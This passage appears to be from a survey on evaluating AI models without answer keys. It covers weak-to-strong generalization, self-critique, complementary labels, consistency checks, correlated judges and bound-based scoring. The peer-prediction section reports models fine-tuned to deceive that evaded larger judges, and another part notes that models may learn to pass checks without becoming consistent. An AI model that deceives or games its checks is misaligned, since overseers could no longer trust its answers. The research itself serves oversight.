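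Most of that shortfall did not come from weak supervision. A large model trained on true labels from the old domain also fell 5.22 points short in the new one. Training on weak labels widened the gap by another 0.23 points for ANCHOR, and by 1.05 to 2.83 points for three competing methods. ANCHOR therefore came very close to the ceiling set by the model trained on the old domain, but stayed well below the ceiling set by the model trained on the new one. Both ceilings are legitimate, because the gap to the first measures how much damage the weak labels did, and the gap to the second measures how much better a reward model could be in the new domain.

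Students can also end up worse than their supervisors, which makes the PGR negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this for 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. It can also happen without a change of domain. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, a student trained with one of the methods that Lang and colleagues tested scored 61.0%, while its supervisor scored 64.9%, a PGR of −16%.

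### Why students improve on their supervisors

A theory of the effect would help in judging whether a PGR from one experiment is likely to hold elsewhere. Dong and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which both models are linear and both can represent the task well. The supervisor's errors then come mainly from noise in the *n* labels it learned from. Let *w* be the number of dimensions in the supervisor's features, *s* the number in the student's, *o* the overlap between them, and *N* the number of examples that the supervisor labels. The error due to noise is then proportional to

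supervisor: w / n

student: o / n + (s / N) × (w − o) / n

The student inherits the supervisor's noise where their features overlap, but elsewhere the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the task of identifying a car's make. A supervisor that relies on body shape makes mistakes that have little to do with the logo. Those mistakes look random to a student that relies on the logo, and they average out over many examples.

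With w = 40, s = 10, o = 5 and N = 1,000, the student's error is 5.35/n, 87% lower than the supervisor's 40/n. If the student uses the same 40 dimensions as its supervisor, the overlap is complete and the student's error is no lower than the supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues got results that support the same conclusion. When they flipped labels at random, the student was much more accurate than the labels. When they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which made it trivial to copy, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. These drops are a problem for the analogy with human overseers, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing may be able to predict human mistakes easily.

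Later theory has tried to identify what the student needs to outperform its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations gave the student a structural advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages close fitting) or an early end to training. The paper's analysis starts with a teacher and student of the same kind, without any such advantage, and emphasises how many examples the teacher labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some regression problems and under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Researchers can measure disagreement without true labels, but without them it is harder to tell whether the assumptions hold.

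*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a measure from the internal representations of the supervisor and student models. In one experiment, 28 smaller language models each supervised the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the measure correlated strongly with how well the students performed. Computing it requires no labels, so it could help in choosing a supervisor. Verifying the correlation required true labels, though, and the measure does not provide a ceiling.

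### What a model can recognise and explain

The reference can also come from the model's own ability to recognise better work. If a model can tell that one of its answers is worse than another, it could have done better than the worse one, whatever the best possible answer might be. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, turned this into a measurement. Their main task was summarising a passage with respect to a given topic. They trained the same model to write answers, to judge whether an answer has flaws and to describe the flaws, so that anything it had learned would be available for all three. They then measured the quality of answers under three conditions:

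- **Generating (G).** The model writes one answer.
- **Discriminating (D).** The model writes two answers, and its own judgement of which is less likely to be flawed selects one.
- **Critiquing (C).** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less damaging critique is selected.

| Gap | Calculation | Meaning if positive |
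|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G | The model can tell when its answers are poor |
| GC | C − G | Its critiques help a person choose the better answer |
| CD | D − C | It detects flaws that its critiques don't get across |

One measure of quality was how often the selected answer beat a single answer from the same model. Single answers score 50% by definition. Perfect selection from two answers scores 75%, because half the time the better answer is compared with itself, which counts as a draw (half a win), and the other half it wins. This ceiling can be calculated without writing an ideal summary. But it applies only to choosing between two of the model's own answers, so if both are bad, perfect selection still returns a bad one.

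The GD and GC gaps were positive except where models couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap was also positive on summaries and showed no trend across the five models tested, so the more capable models were not getting better at explaining what they detected. It was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and a reading test.

The CD gap measures unspoken knowledge imperfectly. It can be negative because a person, or a program in the case of the puzzles, checks each critique, while the discriminator gets no such help. Reasons unrelated to any particular flaw can also make the gap positive. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might mark a summary down because it recognises the style of a labeller whose summaries often have problems, without having detected a problem in that summary.

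All three measurements can also miss information that the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned from medical texts that two drugs are dangerous together, but the people who labelled its training data never noticed when an answer left out the warning. The model's answers omit it too. Its discriminator has learned to predict the labellers' verdicts, so it approves those answers. Its critiques follow the labellers' critiques, which never mentioned the interaction. Every gap is therefore zero, just as it would be for a model whose answers already used everything it had learned. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their approach doesn't deal with problems a model cannot put into words.

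Lang and colleagues assess the large model's knowledge more directly, by training a classifier to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Where the prediction is confident, the student learns from the large model's own answer, and elsewhere from a refined version of the weak label. On SciQ with the newer supervisor, this raised the student's score from 88.1% to 90.6% and the PGR from 45% to 71%. It is encouraging that the classifier also worked on datasets it wasn't trained on, but they trained it by comparing the model's answers with true labels.

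### A simulated expert

A weak-to-strong experiment uses true labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and score every model at the end. True labels also tend to influence the choice of method. On MATH, the best first-round filter for DeepSeek kept problems on which at least 30% of the supervisor's answers agreed, and gave a PGR of 119.5%. For Llama 3, the best threshold was 70%. Someone who had no labels for DeepSeek and used the Llama 3 threshold would have got a PGR of 61%. Shi and colleagues say that the best thresholds vary a good deal between tasks and that choosing them automatically is an open problem.

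Burns and colleagues measured a similar effect. On the language tasks, using true labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised the PGR by about 10 points. They call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. But they did check their methods against true labels many times during development. To limit the effect on their results, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

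The comparison of generating (G), discriminating (D) and critiquing depends just as much on outside judgement. For summaries, human labellers supplied the ground truth, and they found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques, so they were evidently missing many without them. Saunders and colleagues don't expect to know G and D for difficult tasks. One workaround they suggest is Cotra's sandwiching, which again relies on an expert.

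Both approaches simulate a missing expert on tasks with known answers, and neither can replace an expert when the answers are unknown. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that true labels will not be available for tasks that people can't evaluate, and they use them for "scientific and evaluation purposes". They argue that the problem of overseeing superhuman models has to be solved before it becomes serious, so methods need testing now on a similar problem. A simulation with two models is fast, works for almost any task with labels and needs no human participants, which also makes PGR a convenient target for automated researchers. Finding that one method recovers, say, 80% of the gap and another 25% would be useful even years before anyone has to rely on either.

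They also propose listing the ways the simulation differs from the real problem and testing whether each one matters. For example, GPT-4 had probably seen human answers to similar questions during its general training, which might make its abilities unusually easy to bring out. So they ran a version with image models, in which the student had never seen any image labels before the weak supervisor's. The PGR was still around 50%.

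This is a good defence of using simulations to compare methods, but a weaker defence of the trained ceiling, because plain accuracy is enough to rank methods. The ceiling adds an estimate of the room for improvement, and that estimate changes with the training recipe, the data and the size of the gap.

Even the ranking of methods may depend on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different patterns of error, and both the students' results and the benefit of the confidence term varied widely across the sets. As one check, they suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results are similar.

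## Estimating correctness without an answer key

Scoring against labels and training a ceiling model both require somebody to know the right answers. When nobody does, several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how often a model is right from weaker evidence, such as an expert's judgment that one option is wrong or a contradiction between two of the model's answers. Turning this evidence into an estimate requires assumptions, and most of the problems with these methods come from those assumptions.

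### Ruling out one option

A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness but quite sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates a model's accuracy from judgements like this, known as complementary labels. For each question, the protocol picks one of the K options at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary label. Because the protocol picks the option at random, a complementary label is equally likely to fall on any of the wrong options.

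Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels on which the model picked the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out the same one is 1 / (K − 1). Therefore

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

Ruling out one wrong option per question can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 5% of the time, and it picks each of the other two wrong options just as often, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%.

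The estimate is less precise than ordinary scoring, because only about one in three of the model's mistakes falls on the ruled-out option, and the formula multiplies any sampling error in q by three. With *n* labels of either kind, the variances are

complementary: (K − 1)² × q(1 − q) / n = 9 × 0.0475 / n = 0.4275 / n

ordinary: A(1 − A) / n = 0.85 × 0.15 / n = 0.1275 / n

The first is 3.35 times the second. A thousand ordinary labels would give the accuracy to within about 2.2 percentage points, and matching that would take about 3,350 complementary labels. With K options and accuracy A, the multiplier is 1 + (K − 2) / A, which grows quickly as the number of options rises and accuracy falls. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

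Yin and colleagues first tested the method on standard benchmarks. On MedQA-USMLE, which contains medical licensing questions, the average estimate from 300 complementary labels was 92.67% over three runs, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the figures were 77.0% and 78.0%, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the close average was partly luck. The method did worst on a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, where the model's estimated accuracy was 19% with ordinary labels and 11% with complementary labels, the latter with a standard error of about 16 points. Results improved when the researchers combined the two kinds of label and gave more weight to the more precise one. They also used complementary labels as feedback in an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents beat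 hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

In all of these tests, the researchers generated the complementary labels from answer keys, so the results support the arithmetic but don't show how well real specialists would do. Suppose specialists rule out only far-fetched options, which the model also avoids. Then q might fall to 0.025, and a model that is right 85% of the time would appear to be right 92.5% of the time. If specialists instead wrongly rule out the correct answer in 1% of their labels, q rises to 0.058 and the estimate drops to 82.6%. Yin and colleagues suggest that existing variants of complementary labels might handle biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields.

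Complementary labels suit tasks that are too broad for any single expert, but they don't help with tasks that are beyond all the experts together. If each of the four specialists can reliably say yes or no about one field, they could produce the whole answer key by combining their answers. Asking them in turn until one says yes or three have said no takes 2.25 consultations per question on average, so 100 consultations would settle about 44 questions. Sending 100 questions to one random specialist each would give an estimate for the 85% model about as precise as one from 47 ordinary labels. Since the precision is nearly the same, the main gain is that nobody has to route one case through several departments.

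### Contradictions between answers

People need to know even less to use a consistency check, only how the answers to two questions must be related. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that put Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Argentina couldn't win without getting through the group stage, so the model should have put the chance of getting through at 50% or more. If it put that chance at 40%, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, though we couldn't tell which.

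One check is to ask a model for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which must add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 20% to "over half of US senators will be women in 2035" and 60% to "half or fewer will be". These add up to only 80%, so whatever the right probability is, the two forecasts are off by a total of at least 20 points, and at least one is off by 10 or more.

Now suppose the model answers 20% and 80%. It passes because the two sum to 100%, but 70% and 30% would also pass, as would 50% and 50%. A model with no information about the future could answer 50% to every question and pass this check. It would also pass the paraphrase check, which asks the same question in different words, and a check based on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A).

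When questions have yes-or-no answers, the rate at which a model contradicts itself sets limits on its possible accuracy. If a model gives the same answer to a question and to its opposite, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. Suppose this happens on 10% of pairs. Those pairs add 5 percentage points to the model's accuracy and 5 to its error rate. On the other 90% of pairs, the model is either right both times or wrong both times, and comparing its answers doesn't show which. Its accuracy is therefore between 5% and 95%. A model that never contradicts itself could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

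Fluri and colleagues found many contradictions in models from 2023. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

In the last column, the instruction nearly eliminated the contradictions it was aimed at, but the paraphrase results got slightly worse and the results on Bayes' rule didn't improve. This is a reason for caution about training a model to pass such checks, because a low rate of contradictions on one check may mean only that the model has learned to pass it.

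Consistency checks are more convincing for finding individual mistakes, even in systems that no human could correct by judgement alone. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that plays far better than any person. When a player has only one legal move, the engine's evaluation of the position should be the same before and after the move. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 such positions. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored boards in ways that make no difference to the game, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In one position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered the chance to 0% after Black made that move.

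Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method that targeted failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues note that superhuman engines of different designs vary in consistency, and that stronger engines are not necessarily more consistent. The rate of contradictions is therefore a poor way to rank systems, and they warn that a model can have faults even when no contradictions are found.

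### Predicting what others will answer

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest answers from crowds by comparing different respondents' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4. The obvious answer, 3, is the ratio of the radii, but it leaves out the turn added by travelling around the larger circle. The person who set the question for the 1982 SAT, the American university entrance test, got it wrong.

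Suppose Alice and Bob each answer the puzzle and also predict the other's answer. Alice says 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3. Bob says 3 and predicts that Alice will say 3. Only Alice's prediction is correct, so someone who knows no geometry has a reason to trust her answer. A person who sees through a common mistake can often guess that others will make it, but someone who makes it has no way to guess what the better-informed person will say.

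This works only if both are honest. If we reward Alice for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict herself, she does best by making a careful prediction and then answering the puzzle at random. The version for language models therefore drops the separate predictions and adds another model, here called the predictor. The predictor estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's, and Alice's score is

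log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the predicted probability of Bob's answer from 20% to 40%, she scores log 2, or about 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 10%, she scores about −0.69. The models take turns as Alice and Bob, and a model's total score measures how useful its answers were for predicting the other models' answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs about how the answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium, which means no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and also prove an approximate version of the result for models with different beliefs, provided there are many models and their beliefs come from the same population.

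Peer prediction worked well in experiments even with very weak predictors. A model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned to give deceptive answers, then trained to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In a separate test of telling honest from deceptive answers, model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size difference of more than 100 times. This is encouraging for oversight, because the overseer may be much less capable than the model. But the deceptive models in that test were following an instruction to deceive and had honest copies of themselves in the same pool, so the results don't show what would happen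 if most of the pool were deceptive.

Shared mistakes are a more ordinary problem. If Alice also believes the answer is 3, her answer and Bob's predict each other very well, so their scores don't reveal that both are wrong. The score also can't distinguish the truth from a consistent code. If every model swapped yes and no, their answers would be just as useful for predicting one another once the predictor had learned the swap. The theorems cover a model that lies alone, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group of models, possibly with some people in it, but describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

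They also point out that peer prediction gives a model no incentive to report something that only it knows, because that information can't help predict the other models' reports. This makes the method awkward for overseeing a model that is well ahead of the rest, since it doesn't reward the knowledge that sets that model apart.

### When judges make the same mistakes

It is hard to assemble a diverse group of language models, because they tend to be wrong about the same things. This also weakens a simpler and more common method, which is to have several models judge an answer and trust the majority. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

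effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%). With independent errors, that would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the average correlation, so the first panel could never be worth more than 2.6 independent judges, or the second more than 4.8.

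Ignoring the correlation can produce false conclusions about which system is better. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better until they accounted for the shared errors.

Choosing more capable judges may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies. Agreement among the most capable judges may therefore be the weakest evidence that an answer is correct.

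Mixing different kinds of judge has not removed the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated too. The paper offers several possible explanations, including shared training data, unstated conventions among the human raters, and disagreement between those raters. The last two affect how we read all of these figures, because when every judge disagrees with the recorded label, the judges may share a blind spot, but the label may also be wrong or arbitrary.

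Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. This again requires true labels, though perhaps only a few.

### How many labels a judge can save

If a judge's verdicts are easy to collect but biased, researchers can use a few true labels to estimate the bias and correct a very large number of verdicts. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, even the best unbiased correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed. This condition is typical at the frontier, where a new model is often better than any model available to judge it.

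Without a correction, scoring models against a judge's answers can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the key. Model X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model Y gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, so their true scores are 85 and 90. But each extra right answer disagrees with the judge and is marked wrong, so X scores 95 and Y scores 90. Real models' answers don't overlap this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed substantially, even though the judge was 79% accurate.

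To see why the correction is limited, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. In a favourable case, the judge catches every real mistake but raises an equal number of false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, and half of those flags are justified. With unlimited verdicts, we know the 20% almost exactly, but we need true labels to estimate the proportion of flags that are justified.

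Out of 1,000 true labels, about 200 fall on flagged answers. From these, the proportion of justified flags is estimated at 50%, with a margin of about 7 points. Because only a fifth of the answers are flagged, the margin on the model's accuracy is a fifth of that, or 1.4 points. Counting mistakes directly in the same 1,000 labels would give a margin of 1.9 points, and reducing it to 1.4 would take 1,800 labels. Each true label used with the judge is therefore as informative as 1.8 labels used without it. If the judge is wrong as often as the model, this factor approaches 2 as the model's mistakes become rarer, but never exceeds it.

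The judge makes errors as often as the model does, so measuring the judge's error rate takes nearly as much work as measuring the model's. The factor of 1.8 also assumed that the judge's errors were of the most helpful kind. If the judge instead catches only half of the model's mistakes and raises one false alarm for each mistake it catches, its verdicts are still right 90% of the time, but the factor falls to about 1.25. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any rate of agreement from 50% to just under 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves no labels. Developers often justify using a judge by its high rate of agreement with human experts, but this is not enough to show that it will save labels.

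In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the factor usually stayed below two, often well below. The clear exception was a flagship model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model it grades could make each label worth up to four labels. Because the theorem concerns error rates, it still applies to better judges if the models they judge improve equally fast. It also applies to human judges, such as crowd workers who are right less often than the model they are grading.

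### Ranking models by critique

Judging a single alleged error in an answer may be easier than judging the whole answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare models, counting an answer as correct if no other model can show a specific, checkable error in it. The method has four steps.

1. A model writes a question along with its own answer. The other models look for errors in both, and the question survives only if nobody finds one.
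2. The other models answer the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts each answer or points to an error, such as a counterexample or an invalid step.
4. A panel of models rules on the alleged error. If the panel is not unanimous, people decide, and they only have to consider that one error.

The researchers tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 352 mathematics questions that the models had written. The human decisions took about 90 hours. A statistical model then turned the results into ratings, estimating a strength for each answering model and a difficulty for each question. The probability that an answer survives is

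1 / (1 + e^−(strength − difficulty))

When strength equals difficulty, the answer survives half the time, and when it is one unit higher, it survives 73% of the time.

The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on three human-written mathematics competitions. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something real, although much of the ranking was easy because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the frontier models of late 2025, and the four strongest were close together. More strikingly, the ranking hardly changed when a single model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, replaced the humans making the decisions. This supports the idea that a weak overseer can judge narrow claims about work it could not have produced.

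An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked for some of these errors by collecting pairs of surviving answers to the same question and using GPT-5.4 to identify pairs that could not both be true. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs (4.2%), each of which must contain at least one wrong answer that the critics missed. Among pairs from frontier models, the share was at most 0.4%. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers go undetected as models improve. However, if frontier models also share more of their mistakes, there would be fewer incompatible pairs even if the number of undetected errors stayed the same.

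The method also requires a subject in which critics can point to specific errors. Mathematics and programming are good candidates, but the researchers caution against using the method for subjects such as ethics or policy analysis. Correctness is relative to the critics, so an answer that survives today may fail when somebody reruns the test with stronger ones.

### Ranking models by how they solve easy problems

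*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers another proposal, for benchmarks on which the best models get nearly everything right. It examines whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how well it would do on hard ones. The researchers took problems that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and collected correct solutions from that generation of models and the next. A judge model compared the solutions in pairs without seeing any scores. The researchers then used the earlier models, whose ability on harder problems was already known, to convert the judge's preferences into predictions of the newer models' ability on those problems.

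For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. Simple features such as solution length were much less informative. The method was also more accurate than that assumption for all six closed models tested on coding tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, even though the judge did not have access to their reasoning.

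The method failed on a new kind of model. In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved sharply at mathematics. Predictions based on the previous generation underestimated their ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models, compared with 0.24 for the three conventional models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. An evaluator with no hard problems to check against would have had no warning of the mistake, at a time when knowing the models' real ability mattered a great deal.

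This method also needs more known answers than it may seem to. The researchers used answer keys to the easy problems to select correct solutions, and keys to the hard ones to measure the earlier models' ability. It does save the work of writing new, harder problems for each generation of models.

### Accuracy and rank without a ceiling

Complementary labels and corrected judges estimate accuracy, so at best they replace the answer key. With enough cases, they could have recovered the scores of 60 and 74 in the invented medical test, but not the 88 that doctors obtained from the model. Such an estimate can still be enough for a user who knows how many errors are tolerable.

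Peer prediction and critique mainly produce rankings, and transcripts place a model on a scale set by earlier models. None of these scales has a maximum that marks the best achievable result. In the rating formula that Marro and colleagues use, adding five units to every model's strength and every question's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so ratings show only how far apart the models are. A ranking can show that lower-ranked results fall short of the best achievable, but not whether the top-ranked result does too. The same difficulty arises with open problems where anyone can check a solution but nobody knows the best one.

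## Scoring tasks whose best solution is unknown

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, and people who build tests around them generally see no need to know the best possible score. A program can determine which of two models' valid solutions to the same problem is better, whatever the best possible solution may be. A model that beats every earlier solution has made progress, even if nobody knows how much better a solution could be.

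The argument relies on the difference between checking that a solution is valid and knowing that it is the best. A school timetable is valid if no teacher or room has two classes at the same time, and a secretary can check that in an afternoon. But to know that it gives pupils the fewest possible free periods, somebody would have to show that every timetable with fewer is invalid.

### Bounds on the best solution

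The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. David Gregory and Isaac Newton discussed the problem in 1694, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026). Newton correctly thought the answer in three dimensions was 12, while Gregory suspected 13. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, as Cohn and Li (2024) note in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*.

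The best known arrangement in eleven dimensions has 604 spheres. A program can check it by confirming that the directions from the centre to any two spheres are at least 60 degrees apart. This takes 604 × 603 / 2 = 182,106 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

The check proves that the kissing number is at least 604, but not that 605 spheres won't fit. Ruling that out takes a proof about every possible arrangement, and the best proof so far excludes only 869 or more. The kissing number K in eleven dimensions therefore satisfies

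604 ≤ K ≤ 868

More generally, if L is the best value found and a proof shows that nothing exceeds U, then the optimum is at most U, and

L / optimum ≥ L / U

Here L/U is 604/868, or 69.6%. The known arrangement has at least 69.6% of the greatest possible number of spheres, and it may have all of them. (When smaller is better, as with the number of steps in a calculation, the best value found is the upper bound and a proof supplies the lower one.)

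The gain from recent work is just as uncertain. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs by trial and error, raised the record from 592 to 593, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Later work raised it to 604. The optimum is at most 276 spheres above 592, so the 12 extra spheres closed at least 4.3% (12/276) of the distance to it, and possibly all of it.

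Cohn and Li's table of bounds shows how much the guarantee varies between dimensions.

| Dimension | Best found (L) | Proven limit (U) | L/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 553 | 92% |
| 11 | 604 | 868 | 70% |
| 12 | 841 | 1,355 | 62% |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 52% |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 100% |

A low percentage may mean that the arrangement is poor or that the proven upper limit is too high. If someone proved that no more than 700 spheres fit in eleven dimensions, the same arrangement of 604 would be guaranteed to reach at least 86% of the maximum.

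Without a tight bound, an overseer can't be sure that a solution is the best possible, even if nobody has improved on it for decades or no small change improves it. In 17 dimensions, John Leech's 1967 arrangement of 5,346 spheres held the record for 57 years, and it has no room for another sphere. But Cohn and Li changed the signs of some coordinates and got an arrangement of the same size with room for 384 more. In 12 dimensions, *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) found a place for an 841st sphere.

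### Scoring against the best known result

If the optimum is unknown, one can divide a result by the best known one. Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, built a benchmark on this idea, with 69 problems from 14 families. Each asks for a mathematical object that is as good as possible by some measure, and as far as Zhang knows, nobody has found the optimum for any of them. The score for a valid answer is

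relative quality = value of the answer / value of the reference

Zhang divides the model's result by the best published result, or the reverse for problems where smaller is better. An invalid answer scores zero. In one problem, the model has to draw a network with as many points as possible, in which each point has at most four neighbours and no two points are more than five steps apart. The best published network has 364 points. GPT-6 Astra submitted one with 203, for a score of 203/364, or 0.56. Scores aren't capped at 1, so a network of 400 points would score 1.10.

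An answer counts as valid only after two separately written programs have checked it, so describing an answer persuasively doesn't raise a model's score. The reference is a published record for 30 of the problems. Zhang generated the references for the other 39 with his own algorithms and warns that they may be weaker than what mathematicians have published. The overall score is the average over all 69 problems, times 100.

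| Model (high effort) | 30 published records | 39 constructed baselines | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 69.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.76 | 1.04 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with code and web access | 0.961 | 1.37 | 119.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra with code and web access | 0.998 | 1.76 | 143.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with code and web access | 0.985 | 2.43 | 180.1 |

With code and web access, Astra matched 29 of the 30 published records, and Luna and Opus matched 23 each. None of them beat a record. Astra and Opus each beat 33 of the 39 baselines, and Luna beat 25.

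A score of 1 therefore means very different things in the two groups. A model scores 1 against a published record by equalling the best result mathematicians have achieved, sometimes over decades. It scores 1 against a baseline by equalling the better of a known construction that Zhang programmed and the result of a ten-second search.

The two kinds of reference can be far apart, as they are for one problem that has both. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to N with seven colours, for as large an N as possible, so that no colour contains two numbers and their sum. (The two numbers may be the same, so 1 and 2 need different colours.) Zhang's algorithms reach N = 1,093, and the published record is 1,696. A model that matched the record would score 1.00 against the record and 1.55 against the algorithms, while one that only matched the algorithms would score 0.64 and 1.00. Zhang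 sensibly used the record here, but had only the weaker kind of reference for 39 problems.

This makes the overall ranking sensitive to a few problems. In one problem about codes, Astra's answer was nine times the size of the baseline, which earned it 13 of its 143 points. Zhang notes that Opus's overall lead comes mainly from that problem and one other family of problems. On the published records, Astra was slightly ahead.

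High scores on published records may also overstate a model's ability, because a model with web access may be able to look up a record and copy it. Copying would explain exact matches without any new mathematics. Astra averaged only 0.76 without tools. Beating a record is much better evidence of ability than matching it, because nobody has published a better result to copy.

A score near 1 doesn't mean the answer is near the optimum, either. Zhang gives an example with *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate can take three values. In six dimensions, the record is 112 points, and a proof shows that no larger set exists. In twelve dimensions, Astra's answer of 12,544 points scored 0.97 against the reference of 12,928, but the proven upper limit is 50,571. The answer is therefore only guaranteed to be at least about 25% of the optimum.

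Zhang therefore reports a second measure, called gap closed, for the 64 problems with a proven limit. It compares the improvement over the reference with the improvement that the limit allows, using logarithms:

gap closed = ln(answer / reference) / ln(limit / reference)

For the step from 593 to 604 in eleven dimensions, this gives ln(604/593) / ln(868/593), or 4.8%. An answer that doesn't beat the reference gets zero. With tools, Opus averaged 7.5%, Astra 6.3% and Luna 4.7%. Since none of the models beat a published record, these scores came entirely from the 34 baseline problems that have a proven limit. On those problems alone, Opus averaged about 14%.

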